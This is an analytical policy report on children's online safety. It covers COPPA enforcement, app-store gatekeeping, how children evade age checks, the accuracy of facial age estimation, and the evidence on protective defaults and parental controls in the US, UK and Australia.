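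It's also hard to separate the effects of Google's policies from those of the statute. The researchers say the 2018 results helped prompt the FTC to act, and that the app stores responded. Google also had reason to take COPPA seriously because it had paid $170 million over YouTube in 2019. Without the law, Google might never have written these rules, even though COPPA doesn't require it to police its store. The law exempts platforms that merely offer access to other companies' products for children.

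A gatekeeper isn't enough by itself, either. Google already controlled the store in 2018, and its developers had already promised to obey COPPA, yet most of the apps had potential violations. Google then changed its approach by banning particular identifiers and SDKs, which it could check for. The evidence supports giving a gatekeeper specific rules to enforce, but it doesn't show that the gatekeeper matters more than the statute.

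### What the data rules leave alone

An app can protect children's data well and still treat children badly. *Playful but Persuasive* (Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 free children's games popular in German-speaking countries, each with at least 50 million downloads. All had Google's "Teacher Approved" badge, which means teachers and child development experts had reviewed them. Two researchers each played every game for an hour as a four-year-old might, tapping whatever stood out and accepting every offer.

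The researchers found deceptive design in all 20 games, with a median of 5.5 different kinds per game. In some games, a gift icon opened an advert instead of giving the child a present. In one, sad animated pets and emotional notifications urged the child to come back. The researchers counted 500 adverts in 40 hours of play, more than 70% of which children couldn't skip. One advert promoted a "nude scanner" app and contained explicit images.

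The sample is small and adults played the games, so the study can't show how children respond. But it does show that a privacy test can reveal little about a game. COPPA gives a developer no reason to remove the sad pet, because the pet works without personal data. It also permits adverts based only on the game a child is playing, however many the child has to watch.

The results also show that a gatekeeper may not want to fix every problem. Google can remove a game full of adverts as easily as one that leaks data. But stricter limits on adverts could cost it money, because it runs AdMob, an advertising service that about half of the developers in the 2023 survey used. The badge review covered whether the adverts were suitable, and these games passed.

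### FTC enforcement

The FTC investigates COPPA cases and often refers them to the Department of Justice, which files them in court. The FTC brings only a handful of cases a year. Some of the better-known ones are below.

| Year | Company | Main allegation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | InMobi, an advertising network | Collected users' locations, including children's, without proper consent | $1 million |
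| 2019 | Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok | Collected data from children under 13 without consent | $5.7 million |
| 2025 | Cognosphere, a games company | Broke COPPA and misled players about the cost and odds of winning prizes | $20 million |
| 2025 | Disney | Allowed data collection from children watching its YouTube videos | $10 million |
| 2025 | Apitor, a maker of robot toys | Let a third party in China collect children's locations | $500,000, suspended |
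| 2026 | TikTok | Let children under 13 bypass its restricted "Kids Mode" | $400 million, of which $100 million is conditional |

The FTC's defendants include both large companies and small firms whose products plainly appeal to children. The agency has also acted against two anonymous messaging apps, NGL and Sendit. Its five children's privacy actions in the autumn of 2025 each involved a different kind of service, including companion chatbots (chatbots for friendship or romance), according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children’s Privacy Actions*. Whole industries may take these cases as a warning, but a few cases a year can't directly deter thousands of developers.

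Small companies may pay nothing. The law firm Reed Smith explains that Apitor owes nothing if it told the truth about its finances. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), says Apitor's settlement also lacks the independent auditor that the FTC has often required.

YouTube acted on Disney's mislabelled videos years before the FTC did. Disney had labelled whole YouTube channels as not made for children, including some with videos from *Frozen* and *Toy Story*. In mid-2020, YouTube corrected the labels on more than 300 videos and told Disney. According to the FTC, Disney kept labelling by channel and continued to mislabel individual videos. The FTC did not reach a settlement until 2025, but it took a legal order to require Disney to set up a compliance programme.

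TikTok's settlement is among the largest in any COPPA case, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026). TikTok agreed to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million only if the court lifted the 2019 order against Musical.ly. That order requires the company to comply with COPPA and to delete improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it. The settlement includes no finding that TikTok broke the law.

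The judge has so far declined to lift the order. In September 2026 he tentatively ruled that neither side had shown that the order's obligations were unnecessary (Constantin, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, 2026). Three days later he said he would not end the order just because the government asked, according to Law360's *'So What?'*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that he had rejected the whole settlement, but Reuters' *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026) and Law360 describe only a refusal to lift the order.

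The conditional payment is about 17 times the original fine. This suggests that a large company can care more about continuing court supervision than about the accompanying penalty. Still, the government sued TikTok again in 2024, despite the 2019 order.

### The advantage of not knowing

The app studies all look at products that children are expected to use. For general-audience services, COPPA's "actual knowledge" test gives companies a reason not to learn users' ages. Brandenburg and Vandris (2026), in *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks*, advise companies to determine whether they have actual knowledge of users under 13.

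The test makes enforcement uneven. The FTC can cite Disney's cartoons or Apitor's toys as evidence, but it will struggle to build a case against a company with no obvious children's content and no record of its users' ages. A company that asks for a birthdate and mishandles the answer may face more legal risk than one that never asks.

It isn't clear how many companies avoid learning users' ages for this reason. Sun and colleagues found that 40% of 16,568 general apps rated suitable for children or teenagers requested access to location, compared with 4% of apps designed for children, which may mean that protections are weaker in general apps. But many general apps have a good reason to use location, such as giving directions, and a rating that permits children doesn't mean that many children use the app.

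The FTC has started to reduce the advantage companies get from not knowing their users' ages. Cybersecurity Law Report notes that the agency's order against Disney includes an incentive to use age verification. The FTC's February 2026 policy statement also lowered the legal risk of collecting data to check ages. Neither the order nor the statement requires a general-audience company to find out how old its users are.

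### Who could act as the app store for AI?

Several kinds of company could police AI products for children. An AI model provider can cut off a developer that uses its model in a chatbot or a talking toy. A cloud host can stop running the service. A device maker can block the software or, if it runs an app store, remove the app. None of them has quite as much control as Google has over apps in its store.

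A model provider probably comes closest. When a toy sends a child's question to the provider's servers, the provider can see the conversation, which an app store normally can't. But the developer can switch providers, or download an open model and run it independently. A cloud host could still shut that service down, but it may not know the customer's users are children. Device makers often know the ages on family accounts and can remove an app, but the child may be able to open the same chatbot in a browser.

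It would also be harder to check whether chatbot developers were following the rules. The app studies worked because phones sent data directly to advertisers, and researchers could record it on the way. An online chatbot sends a child's words to a server. If the developer then passes them to an advertiser, the transfer happens between servers, where someone testing the phone can't see it. A gatekeeper would need audits or access to the developer's systems. Google's most successful rules were also easy to test, because a tester can see whether an advertising ID leaves the phone. Deciding whether a chatbot pressured a lonely child to keep talking takes judgement, and the answer may change from one conversation to the next.

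The trouble with SDKs is also likely to recur with generative AI. A toy maker that uses another company's model has to find the right privacy settings and trust the supplier to respect them, much as game developers do with advertising software. Alomar and colleagues recommend that SDK companies make the protective settings the default, so that children's privacy doesn't depend on every developer reading the documentation. Model providers could do the same for products that developers register as made for children.

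## How do children get round age limits?

The most common way round an age limit is to enter a false birthdate, often with a parent's knowledge or help. Stronger checks keep some children out, but other children borrow an account, fool the check or move to a service that doesn't check. The net effect of stronger checks is not yet clear.

### Why parents help

The best-known evidence on parents comes from *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011), a survey of 1,007 American parents with a child aged 10 to 14. Facebook's terms excluded children under 13, but 19% of the parents asked about a 10-year-old said the child had an account, as did 32% of those asked about an 11-year-old and 55% of those asked about a 12-year-old.

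In every age group, at least 82% of parents whose child had an account knew about it when the child signed up. Of those who knew that their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped to create the account, or roughly a fifth of all parents surveyed.

Not knowing the rule explains little of this, since 90% of the parents who had helped an underage child knew that Facebook had a minimum age, though some thought it was only a recommendation. More than three-quarters of all parents could imagine letting a child join a service below its minimum age, most often for school or to keep in touch with family, and half would allow it only under supervision. Yet 89% wanted Facebook to have a minimum age, which they put at almost 15 on average. Many parents apparently support a limit for children in general but make an exception for their own child.

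COPPA helps explain why these families had to lie. Many general-audience companies avoid the expense of getting parental consent by excluding under-13s in their terms and asking for a birthdate at sign-up. A family that still wants an account for a younger child has to enter a false birthdate. The company then lacks "actual knowledge" of the child's age and can collect the child's data without parental consent. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2011 that the company had the age limit only because of COPPA.

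boyd and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should avoid privacy rules based on age. Their survey supports the first part of the argument, that the limit led families to lie, better than it supports this remedy. It can't show whether Facebook would have built a safer product for 10-year-olds if COPPA had not existed, or simply admitted them on the same terms as everyone else. The survey is also 15 years old and relies on what parents chose to report, though the researchers note that a survey of children from the same period gave a similar figure for 12-year-olds.

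### What a false birthdate does later

A false birthdate stays on the account as the child grows up. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13, the account will overstate their age by three years until someone corrects it.

| Child's real age | Age on the account | How the service treats the child |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | As a teenager, without the parental consent that COPPA requires |
| 13 | 16 | Without any protection that ends at 16 |
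| 15 | 18 | As an adult, without any teenage protections |
| 18 | 21 | As an adult, correctly for the first time |

A child who claims to be exactly 13 when signing up gets an adult's account five years later, whatever the child's real age. A 10-year-old who does this gets one at 15 and so loses three years of teenage protection. In the 2011 survey, the 10-year-olds with Facebook accounts had joined at an average age of 8.9. If they claimed to be exactly 13, a typical one would have become an adult in Facebook's records shortly before turning 14.

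If the minimum age is raised, children who lie to get past it lose their protections sooner. Under a limit of 16, a 12-year-old who claims to be exactly 16 has an adult's account two years later, at 14. Under a limit of 13, a 12-year-old who claims to be 13 has one at 17. A higher limit therefore needs a stronger age check.

Children who lie about their age can also expose those who tell the truth, as Dey, Ding and Ross found in *The High-School Profiling Attack* in 2013. At the time, Facebook left minors out of searches by school or city and showed outsiders very little of their profiles. But it did not give these protections to students whose accounts gave an adult's age, and their friend lists could reveal classmates. From such lists, the researchers identified most of the students at a target school, including those who had registered truthfully, according to NYU-Poly's *Online Privacy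 Laws Put Children at Greater Risk of Predators, Phishing*. They tested the method on three high schools, NetFamilyNews reported.

The researchers argued that much less information would have leaked without COPPA. Their argument assumes that children would have given their real ages if Facebook had let them in, which fits what parents said in 2011. But more young children might also have joined, which would have brought risks the study did not measure. Facebook could also have prevented much of the leak, whatever the law required, by hiding all users' friend lists from strangers. The study gives stronger evidence that one child's false age can weaken another child's protection than it does about the effects of repealing COPPA.

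### What happened when Britain required stronger checks

Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography or certain other harmful content to keep children away from it with "highly effective" age checks, which do not include asking users to type in a birthdate. In the second half of 2025, 32 services carried out more than 69 million age checks in the UK, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Among 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile who remembered being asked to prove their age, the share who had faced a check stronger than a birthdate form rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026.

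Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents for its 2026 report *The Online Safety Act: Are children safer online?* About a third of the children said they had bypassed an age check in the previous two months, as Farrant (2026) reported in *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*. The most common method was giving a false birthdate, which 13% had done, while 9% had borrowed an account. Some had used another person's identity document or face, or disguised their own face.

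Particle.news' *UK Kids Are Evading Online Age Checks With Simple Tricks, Report Finds* reports that about 26% of parents had allowed a child to get round a check, including 17% who had helped and 9% who knew but did not stop it. The 17% is slightly below the fifth of American parents who had helped a child join Facebook early, although the two surveys asked different questions in different countries.

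The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the survey is less worrying than it looks, because the most common trick was giving a false birthdate. This is a fair point about the technology, since a child who types a false date has not beaten a face scan. But it is little comfort to parents, because children can still get into a service that relies on a birthdate form by entering an earlier year.

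The 32% figure also does not measure how often checks fail. A child who was blocked four times and got through once counts as having bypassed a check, while a child who gave up is not included in the figure. Calculating a failure rate would require counting both attempts and successes for each type of check.

Few children seem to use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get round age limits. A VPN makes a user appear to be in another country, where a service may not apply British age checks. In a March 2026 survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 5% said they had used one in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Ofcom warns that children may have under-reported this, but the figure is well below the 13% who admitted giving a false birthdate over a much shorter period. Surges in VPN downloads or web searches are weaker evidence of what children do, because adults who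 dislike age checks use VPNs too.

### How accurate are face scans near the limit?

British services offer facial age estimation more often than any other age check. It made up 68% of completed checks between July and November 2025 on the pornography services that Ofcom analysed. It appeals to users because it requires no documents, but it is least reliable for people close to the age limit.

Developers of facial age estimation often report its accuracy as the mean absolute error, the average gap between people's estimated and real ages. In 2025, the British company Yoti reported an error of 2.1 years for people aged 18 to 24, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. An error of that size could make an 18-year-old's estimated age about 16 or 20.

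Services deal with this by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling them alcohol. Anyone whose face looks younger than the challenge age must pass a second check. Yoti said its system correctly placed 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds below 21. At that rate, a service with a limit of 18 and a challenge age of 21 would let through about seven in every thousand of these teenagers as adults. Many young adults would have to show a document as well as have their face checked.

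Those figures come from the company, and they combine teenagers who are easy to classify with others who are hard. A 17-year-old is more likely than a 13-year-old to look 21, so the failure rate among 17-year-olds is probably higher than 0.7%. Yoti also reports that it recognises 99% of 6- to 12-year-olds as under 13, a figure with the same weakness. A service with a minimum age of 13 needs to know how often the system accepts 12-year-olds, which it can't tell from an average that includes 6-year-olds.

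An average can also hide differences between groups. Yoti reported that its results for 13- to 17-year-olds varied by 0.7% across three skin-tone groups, which it called "no discernable bias". With an overall success rate of 99.3%, that difference is as large as the overall failure rate. If the system failed for 0.4% of one group and 1.1% of another, children in the second group would be almost three times as likely as those in the first to be mistaken for adults. Yoti's figures do not show that this happened, but because it could, a regulator should compare failure rates as well as success rates. A study for the ICO and Ofcom, published by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, lists "outcome error parity", meaning whether errors fall equally on different groups, as a possible measure of accuracy.

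Ofcom once declined to recommend minimum-age checks because it had "limited independent evidence" that the technology could distinguish between children of different ages well enough, according to Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation*. By March 2026, Ofcom (2026) was telling Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to enforce their minimum ages with highly effective checks.

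Several large platforms prefer age inference, in which software estimates a user's age from activity on the service. (A later section covers estimates based on conversations with a chatbot.) In its summary report, *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom rejected this as a way to enforce a minimum age, because the child must first join and use the service for long enough to leave a record. Ofcom also concluded that social media companies have so far failed to enforce their minimum ages properly. Inference may still help correct an account years after a child entered a false birthdate, but Ofcom found that the models' performance varied and that some may have missed large numbers of children.

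### Checks at 16

Some platforms covered by Australia's under-16 limit rely on age inference to enforce it. In a June 2026 letter, Ofcom told the British government that the evidence did not yet show that age inference models could work for a ban at 16 (Griffiths, 2026). Victoria Baines, an online safety researcher, has described "limited success" so far in removing under-16s' accounts, according to the BBC's *TikTok and YouTube 'not safe enough' for kids, says Ofcom*.

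A large number of removed accounts would not show that the Australian limit is working, because a child may have had several accounts or opened a new one the same day with an older birthdate. Regular surveys of whether under-16s still use each platform would be more informative, especially if they also measured whether children had moved to services outside the ban. Ofcom plans to report on such moves in the first year of Britain's own ban.

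The British ban is due to start in March 2027 and will cover ten of the biggest platforms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK social media ban*. To prepare for it, the regulator published Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. It identified four methods that can reliably establish whether someone is 16 or over:

- matching a photo identity document to a live image of the user's face;
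- asking the user's bank to confirm the age it holds on record;
- using a digital identity service that has already verified the user;
- estimating age from the face, with a second check when the result is uncertain.

According to Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026), Ofcom says facial age estimates can be wrong by several years around the age of 16, so it recommends a challenge age here too. Many 16- and 17-year-olds will probably have to prove their age in another way. About 90% of them have a bank account, but around 150,000 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. A strict check could therefore exclude teenagers who are old enough to use the service.

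The list doesn't include credit cards, mobile network records or email-based checks, which can show that a user is 18 but can't separate a 16-year-old from a 15-year-old. Stanciuc reports that Ofcom also judged self-declaration and parental consent ineffective. A parent's consent can authorise a company to use a child's data, as it does under COPPA, but it doesn't establish the child's age, and the surveys suggest that many parents would help an underage child get round the limit.

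A child can get past even an accurate check by using someone else's account. A check done only at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later. For this reason, Ofcom favours several layers of protection, which could include app stores, operating systems and devices. Ofcom must report on app stores by January 2027.

### Do leaky limits still help?

Two older surveys cited by boyd and colleagues suggest that an age limit may still keep some children out even if many others evade it. In 2011, 45% of American 12-year-olds who went online used a social network, compared with 82% of 13-year-olds. A 2010 European survey found that under-13s were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the most popular one had no age limit.

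Neither comparison is conclusive. Some 12-year-olds may have hidden their accounts from the interviewers, which would exaggerate the jump at 13, and countries differ in more than which social network is most popular. The parents' survey shows no such jump at 13. The share of children on Facebook rose by 23 percentage points between ages 11 and 12, but by only 14 points between 12 and 13, when children were first allowed to join.

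More recent evidence covers pornography sites, and some of it does not rely on what children report. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom recorded the websites and apps that a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds visited on their own devices. About 7% visited at least one pornography site with age checks, including 4% who visited no pornography sites without them. The children who visited only sites with checks spent little time there, which suggests that many left when asked to prove their age.

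The same study also supports the opposite view, that checks push children towards worse services. About half of the children who visited pornography sites reached at least one without age checks, and 47% of the sites that children visited had none. Ofcom found checks on around 90% of the busiest sites in its analysis, but on no more than a quarter of those with little traffic. Many sites that introduced checks lost visitors, while some without them became more popular. Many adults also avoid age checks, so the traffic figures can't show how many children moved. The 47% figure also doesn't measure how much time children spent on sites without checks.

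Weak age checks may do very little to keep children out. In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds still spent time on dating services that used age checks to exclude them. After Ofcom raised the problem, dating services began adding challenge ages and tests that a live person is in front of the camera. Repeating the measurement after those changes would help show how much the quality of a check matters.

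Displacement to other services may be smaller on social media than on pornography sites. One pornography site can easily replace another, but a child who leaves Instagram can't bring all their classmates to a new app. If only a few children fail the age check, they have little reason to join an app where they know nobody. But if most of a class fails at once, they may move together to an app with fewer protections and no age check. A ban on ten named platforms is more likely to cause this kind of group move than a check that children meet one at a time.

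On current evidence, age checks probably reduce casual use, at least where the service applies them properly. They do less to stop determined children, and those who get in may be worse off than if the service had admitted them as children, because their accounts carry an adult's age. A company can limit that harm by giving every account children's protections until it has reliably established the user's age, as the Children's Code already allows. Children would then gain nothing by giving a false birthdate, though adults would have to prove their age to change the settings.

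## Do protective defaults work better than parental controls?

Defaults probably protect more children than parental controls do, because they also cover children whose parents never set up controls. But when researchers tested the child safety features that large platforms advertise, more than half failed, so a default can stay on and still do little to protect children. The evidence for the comparison is indirect, because trials of defaults and pilots of parental controls have measured different things.

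### Why a default matters

A protective default applies without any action from parents. A parental control does nothing until a parent learns that it exists, finds it, sets it up correctly and keeps it on, and families can drop out at any of those steps.

People also tend to keep a preset option. Doing so takes no effort, and people who feel unsure often treat the preset as a recommendation, as Ofcom explains in *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026).

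Two earlier Ofcom trials on mock platforms measured the effect of defaults. In one, adults chose how much sensitive content to see. Of those adults, 24% chose the reduced setting when nothing was preselected, 42% kept it when it was preselected, and 15% switched to it when all content was preselected. In the other trial, about half of children aged 13 to 17 chose not to receive recommendations of harmful content when nothing was preselected, compared with nearly seven in ten when that option was the default.

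The default therefore changed the outcome for about two children in ten. Another five in ten would probably have chosen the safe option anyway, and three in ten rejected it. The share of users who keep a default overstates its effect because it includes everyone who already wanted the setting.

### Ofcom's 2026 experiment

Ofcom's latest trial, run with the research company Verian, covered settings that its Online Safety Act codes already recommend for children. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 and 3,201 adults scrolled through a mock social media feed of 24 posts. After the sixth post, a pop-up invited them to review nine protective settings, which were all already switched on. These hid the user's location, kept them out of friend suggestions and blocked direct messages from strangers.

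The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the settings page:

- a plain page with no warnings;
- a page with a line under each group of settings explaining the risk of turning them off;
- a page that showed this warning only when someone tried to save a change;
- a page that listed all the changes at the end and asked the person to confirm them.

Verian's *Adults and Under 18s Trial* (2026) found that about 94% of each age group finished with every setting on. (The government puts the figure at 95%.) About a quarter of participants never opened the settings page, but even among those who did, 92% left everything on.

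The warnings made no statistically significant difference, but so few people turned anything off that there was little for a warning to prevent. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 4.4% turned off a setting when they had to confirm their changes at the end, compared with 6.6% on the plain page. The researchers made so many comparisons that this gap could easily be due to chance.

All four versions started with the protections on, so the trial shows how many people keep these defaults, but not how many would have chosen the same settings themselves.

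A mock platform also gives people little reason to change a setting. Participants could not exchange messages, and nothing in the feed changed when they turned a protection off. On a real app, a child who can't receive a message from a friend of a friend may soon turn off the block. The session took about ten minutes, including a survey, so the study couldn't measure what children do after a month of living with such restrictions. Ofcom acknowledges that it could not reproduce peer influence or social rewards.

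The survey answers suggest that children on real platforms would change their settings more than the participants did. Among participants who left the default message settings on, 45% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 50% of 16- and 17-year-olds said that in real life they wanted people they weren't connected with to be able to message them. The default may have overridden what they wanted, or they may have seen no point in adjusting a pretend account.

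Many children also misunderstood what the settings would do. Only 34% of 13- to 15-year-olds answered all three questions about particular settings correctly. This supports protective defaults, which protect children even if they don't understand them. It also means that a high retention rate may not reflect informed agreement.

### What real accounts can add

Meta has been running a much larger test since September 2024, when it announced that it would move all teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts. Meta says these accounts are private by default and have the strictest messaging and sensitive-content settings. Teenagers get a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes' use in a day, and the accounts mute notifications between 10pm and 7am. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the protections.

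*Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper from the UK technology department (DSIT), cites a 2025 Meta announcement as part of its evidence that children typically leave default settings on, but gives no percentage.

Figures from real accounts are more realistic than Ofcom's, but a 14-year-old who keeps the restrictions may be happy with them, or may not want to ask a parent to change them. Teen Accounts combine a default with a parental control for this age group, so a retention rate can't separate the effects of the two. The rate among 16- and 17-year-olds without parental supervision would be more informative, because they can change the settings themselves. Neither rate would include children whom Instagram treats as adults because they gave a false birthdate.

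### A default can stay on and still fail

To find out whether Instagram's protections do what Meta claims, researchers set up accounts as teenagers, supervising parents and people trying to reach teenagers. They kept the default settings on the teenage accounts, and tested the accounts immediately and again after two weeks. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), written with other campaign groups, a university research group and the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar, gives the results for 47 safety features:

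- 30 were ineffective or no longer available;
- 9 reduced harm but had notable limitations;
- 8 worked as advertised.

Instagram's Teen Accounts are supposed to stop adults from messaging teenagers who do not follow them, but in one test adults could do so easily, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. A teenager could keep this default on and still receive such messages.

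Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative", SA Observer reported, and said its features reduce unwanted contact and exposure to harmful content. The headline figure, that 64% of the tools were ineffective or gone, warrants some caution. The researchers worked from Meta's list of safety announcements, which included discontinued tools, so the figure is not the failure rate of the protections teenagers have today. Another reason for caution is that Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws. But these points don't explain why an adult's message got through. Meta could answer that criticism by publishing how often strangers' messages reach teenagers' accounts.

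In 2026, researchers at a New York University centre carried out a wider audit, covering Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They concluded that 51 of 86 advertised features failed, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. According to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, they tested each feature in up to three situations: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get round the feature, and an adult trying to reach a teenager.

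Northeastern University reported that 34 of the 51 failed features were broken, meaning that they failed in a way that defeated their purpose or were very easy to get round. Twelve of the 34 were also buried in menus where a child was unlikely to find them. Nine other features were missing, meaning that the researchers could not trigger them at all, and the remaining eight were only buried. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* found that adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenage accounts without restriction.

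Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. Both studies also weight every feature equally, regardless of how many children rely on it. A feature that a determined teenager can get around may still help teenagers who don't try to.

Even so, the audit helps show what defaults can and can't fix. Twenty of the 86 features were hard to find, which matters mainly when someone has to turn them on. Making those features defaults would solve that problem, but it wouldn't fix a feature that doesn't work, such as a message block that lets messages through.

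### Parental controls in practice

The big platforms have recently added more tools, such as parental controls, than new defaults, so it matters how many parents use them. The companies have the best data on this. Cayce Savage, another Meta whistleblower, told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that Meta builds safety features it knows are "largely unused". This is one person's testimony about safety features in general, not parental controls specifically. Fairplay complains that Meta promotes the number of tools it has launched instead of reporting how well they work.

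The tools themselves may be part of the difficulty. Ofcom's *Behavioural audit of parental controls on gaming platforms* (2026) examines the steps parents must take to use the controls on four platforms popular with children. An audit like this can show where parents are likely to give up, but measuring how much the controls benefit children requires following families who use them.

The British government ran a small test of parental controls in May 2026. The research company Savanta interviewed 309 families with a child aged 13 to 17, and all but two of them again in June. In DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), parents in three groups used the controls on their child's phone to restrict Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit for a month, rather than the six weeks originally announced. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked the apps from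 9pm to 7am, and the third removed them. A control group of 78 families changed nothing.

| Restriction | Families | Followed fully | Adapted it slightly | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per app per day | 75 | 32 | 28 | 15 |
| Overnight curfew | 81 | 53 | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 73 | 51 | 19 | 3 |

Parental controls probably work less well in ordinary homes than they did in this study, because these parents had volunteered, received written instructions and knew an interviewer would ask how it had gone. Families could also earn up to £100. Even so, about four in ten did not fully follow the restriction.

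The controls often failed for mundane reasons. Parents forgot PINs, or granted extra time for homework and then forgot to restore the limit. Some set a single 15-minute limit for all the apps combined, and others locked the whole phone by mistake. Children switched to tablets, laptops, browsers and old phones. Some parents confiscated spare devices, and their children looked for other ways around the controls.

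The curfew was easiest to live with. It ran automatically, so parents and children had less to argue about, and children could still talk to their friends during the day. Families in this group reported the most consistent improvements in sleep, and many kept the curfew after the month ended. But many children used the apps more before 9pm and caught up in the morning. The 15-minute limit caused the most arguments, partly because it could cut off a conversation at any time of day. Removing the apps led to the strongest reports of better concentration and the greatest loss of contact with friends.

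None of this shows that the restrictions caused the improvements. Savanta relied on what families said and did not monitor the phones. Families were also placed in groups according to their preferences, so a family that already took phones away at bedtime could choose the curfew and find it easy. The control group helps account for events that affected everyone, such as exams and the half-term holiday, but families who preferred to change nothing may already have differed from the others. DSIT describes the study as exploratory and warns against drawing causal conclusions from it.

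A platform default might also isolate teenagers less than a parent's restriction, because it could apply the same limits to everyone. Most of these teenagers were cut off while their friends carried on as usual, and many said limits would seem fairer if everyone had them.

### From a locked curfew to one that teenagers can turn off

The government is planning defaults for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will still be allowed on social media after the ban for under-16s begins. Platforms will have to block access and mute notifications from midnight to 6am, and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds at all hours. Teenagers will be able to reverse all these settings.

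DSIT cites the family pilots and Ofcom's experiment in support of the curfew, but neither tested a curfew that teenagers could turn off themselves. In the pilots, parents set the curfew and were told to protect it with a passcode only they knew. In Ofcom's experiment, participants could turn the settings off, but the settings never stopped them from doing anything they wanted. A 17-year-old in the middle of a conversation at midnight can turn the curfew off and has an immediate reason to. One 13-year-old in the pilots said they had obeyed an earlier screen-time limit at first, but after a few days "just kept pressing ignore".

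The case for acting on late-night use is stronger than the case for this remedy. Ofcom found that 15- to 17-year-olds spend an average of 6 hours 20 minutes online a day, and are online more than younger children between 11pm and 5am. DSIT also cites Ofcom's 2026 work on persuasive design and time online, which identifies notifications and features such as likes as reasons children stay online for long periods. A regulator can't infer from this how much time children would get back if such features were off by default, or what they would do instead. In the pilots, children often replaced social media with television, games or YouTube.

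Of the children who responded to the government's consultation, 81% called infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end, persuasive, more than said so of any other feature. The planned defaults do not remove it directly, but the government expects teenagers to feel less pressure to keep scrolling once their feeds are no longer personalised. That is plausible, though a platform could still keep them scrolling by filling their feeds with whatever is most popular.

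### What makes a default effective

These studies suggest five criteria for judging a default in any product. A later section applies them to chatbots.

| Criterion | How to check it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is on from the start, without action by the child or parent | Open a new account as a child, and check existing accounts too | Ofcom's earlier trials with and without defaults |
| It does what the company claims | Test it as a child, as a teenager trying to get round it and as an adult stranger | The 2025 and 2026 audits |
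| It works wherever the child logs in | Use the same account on a phone, a laptop and a browser | Device-switching in the family pilots |
| It leaves the child able to do what they mainly use the product for | Ask children what they lost, and count how many turn it off | The curfew compared with the 15-minute limit |
| It stays on unless someone deliberately changes it | Look for prompts to turn it off, and measure retention after several months | Weak: Ofcom measured one short session |

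The first two have the best support. Ofcom's earlier trials compared people who had a default with people who didn't, and the auditors tested the products directly. The next two rest on what families reported. On the third, a platform has an advantage over a parent because it can attach a restriction to the child's account, where it follows the child from phone to laptop. The child would need a second account, or someone else's, to escape it.

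Who should be able to turn off a default is partly a question of values. In Ofcom's survey, 72% of 16- and 17-year-olds supported protective defaults that users can change, and about 64% supported settings that under-18s cannot change. Locking a setting would stop teenagers from switching it off, but would also give them more reason to claim to be adults.

The fourth criterion suggests that the government should not expect 95% of teenagers to keep every new default. Most teenagers lose little when their location is hidden, but turning off a personalised feed removes much of what draws them to TikTok, so they will probably reverse that default far more often. If platforms had to publish retention rates for each setting after six months, regulators could see which defaults teenagers keep.

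## Are children better off?

Surveys of British children can't show whether design codes have made them better off. They do show that the share of children who come across harmful material online has hardly changed since the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025. The Children's Code is almost four years older than those duties, and the surveys began too late to compare children's lives before and after it.

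### What children reported before and after July 2025

Internet Matters' *Children’s Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026) uses the same survey as the organisation's figures on bypassing age checks. The survey is the fifth in an annual series, and 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents answered it between 15 September and 1 October 2025. Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026) uses a separate survey, the Children's Online Safety Tracker, which covers 11- to 17-year-olds. The report compares answers from 1,396 children in March and April 2025 with answers from 1,625 in November and December, about four months after the duties began.

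| What children reported | Survey | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one kind of harm online | Internet Matters | 68% (2024) | 68% (2025) | Flat |
| Seeing sexual content or nudity | Internet Matters | 28% (2024) | 21% (2025) | Down |
| Seeing hate speech | Internet Matters | 29% (2024) | 24% (2025) | Down |
| Any harmful content from a list, in the past four weeks | Ofcom | 70% | 73% | Flat (within the margin of error) |
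| The most harmful kinds of content | Ofcom | 30% | 31% | Flat |
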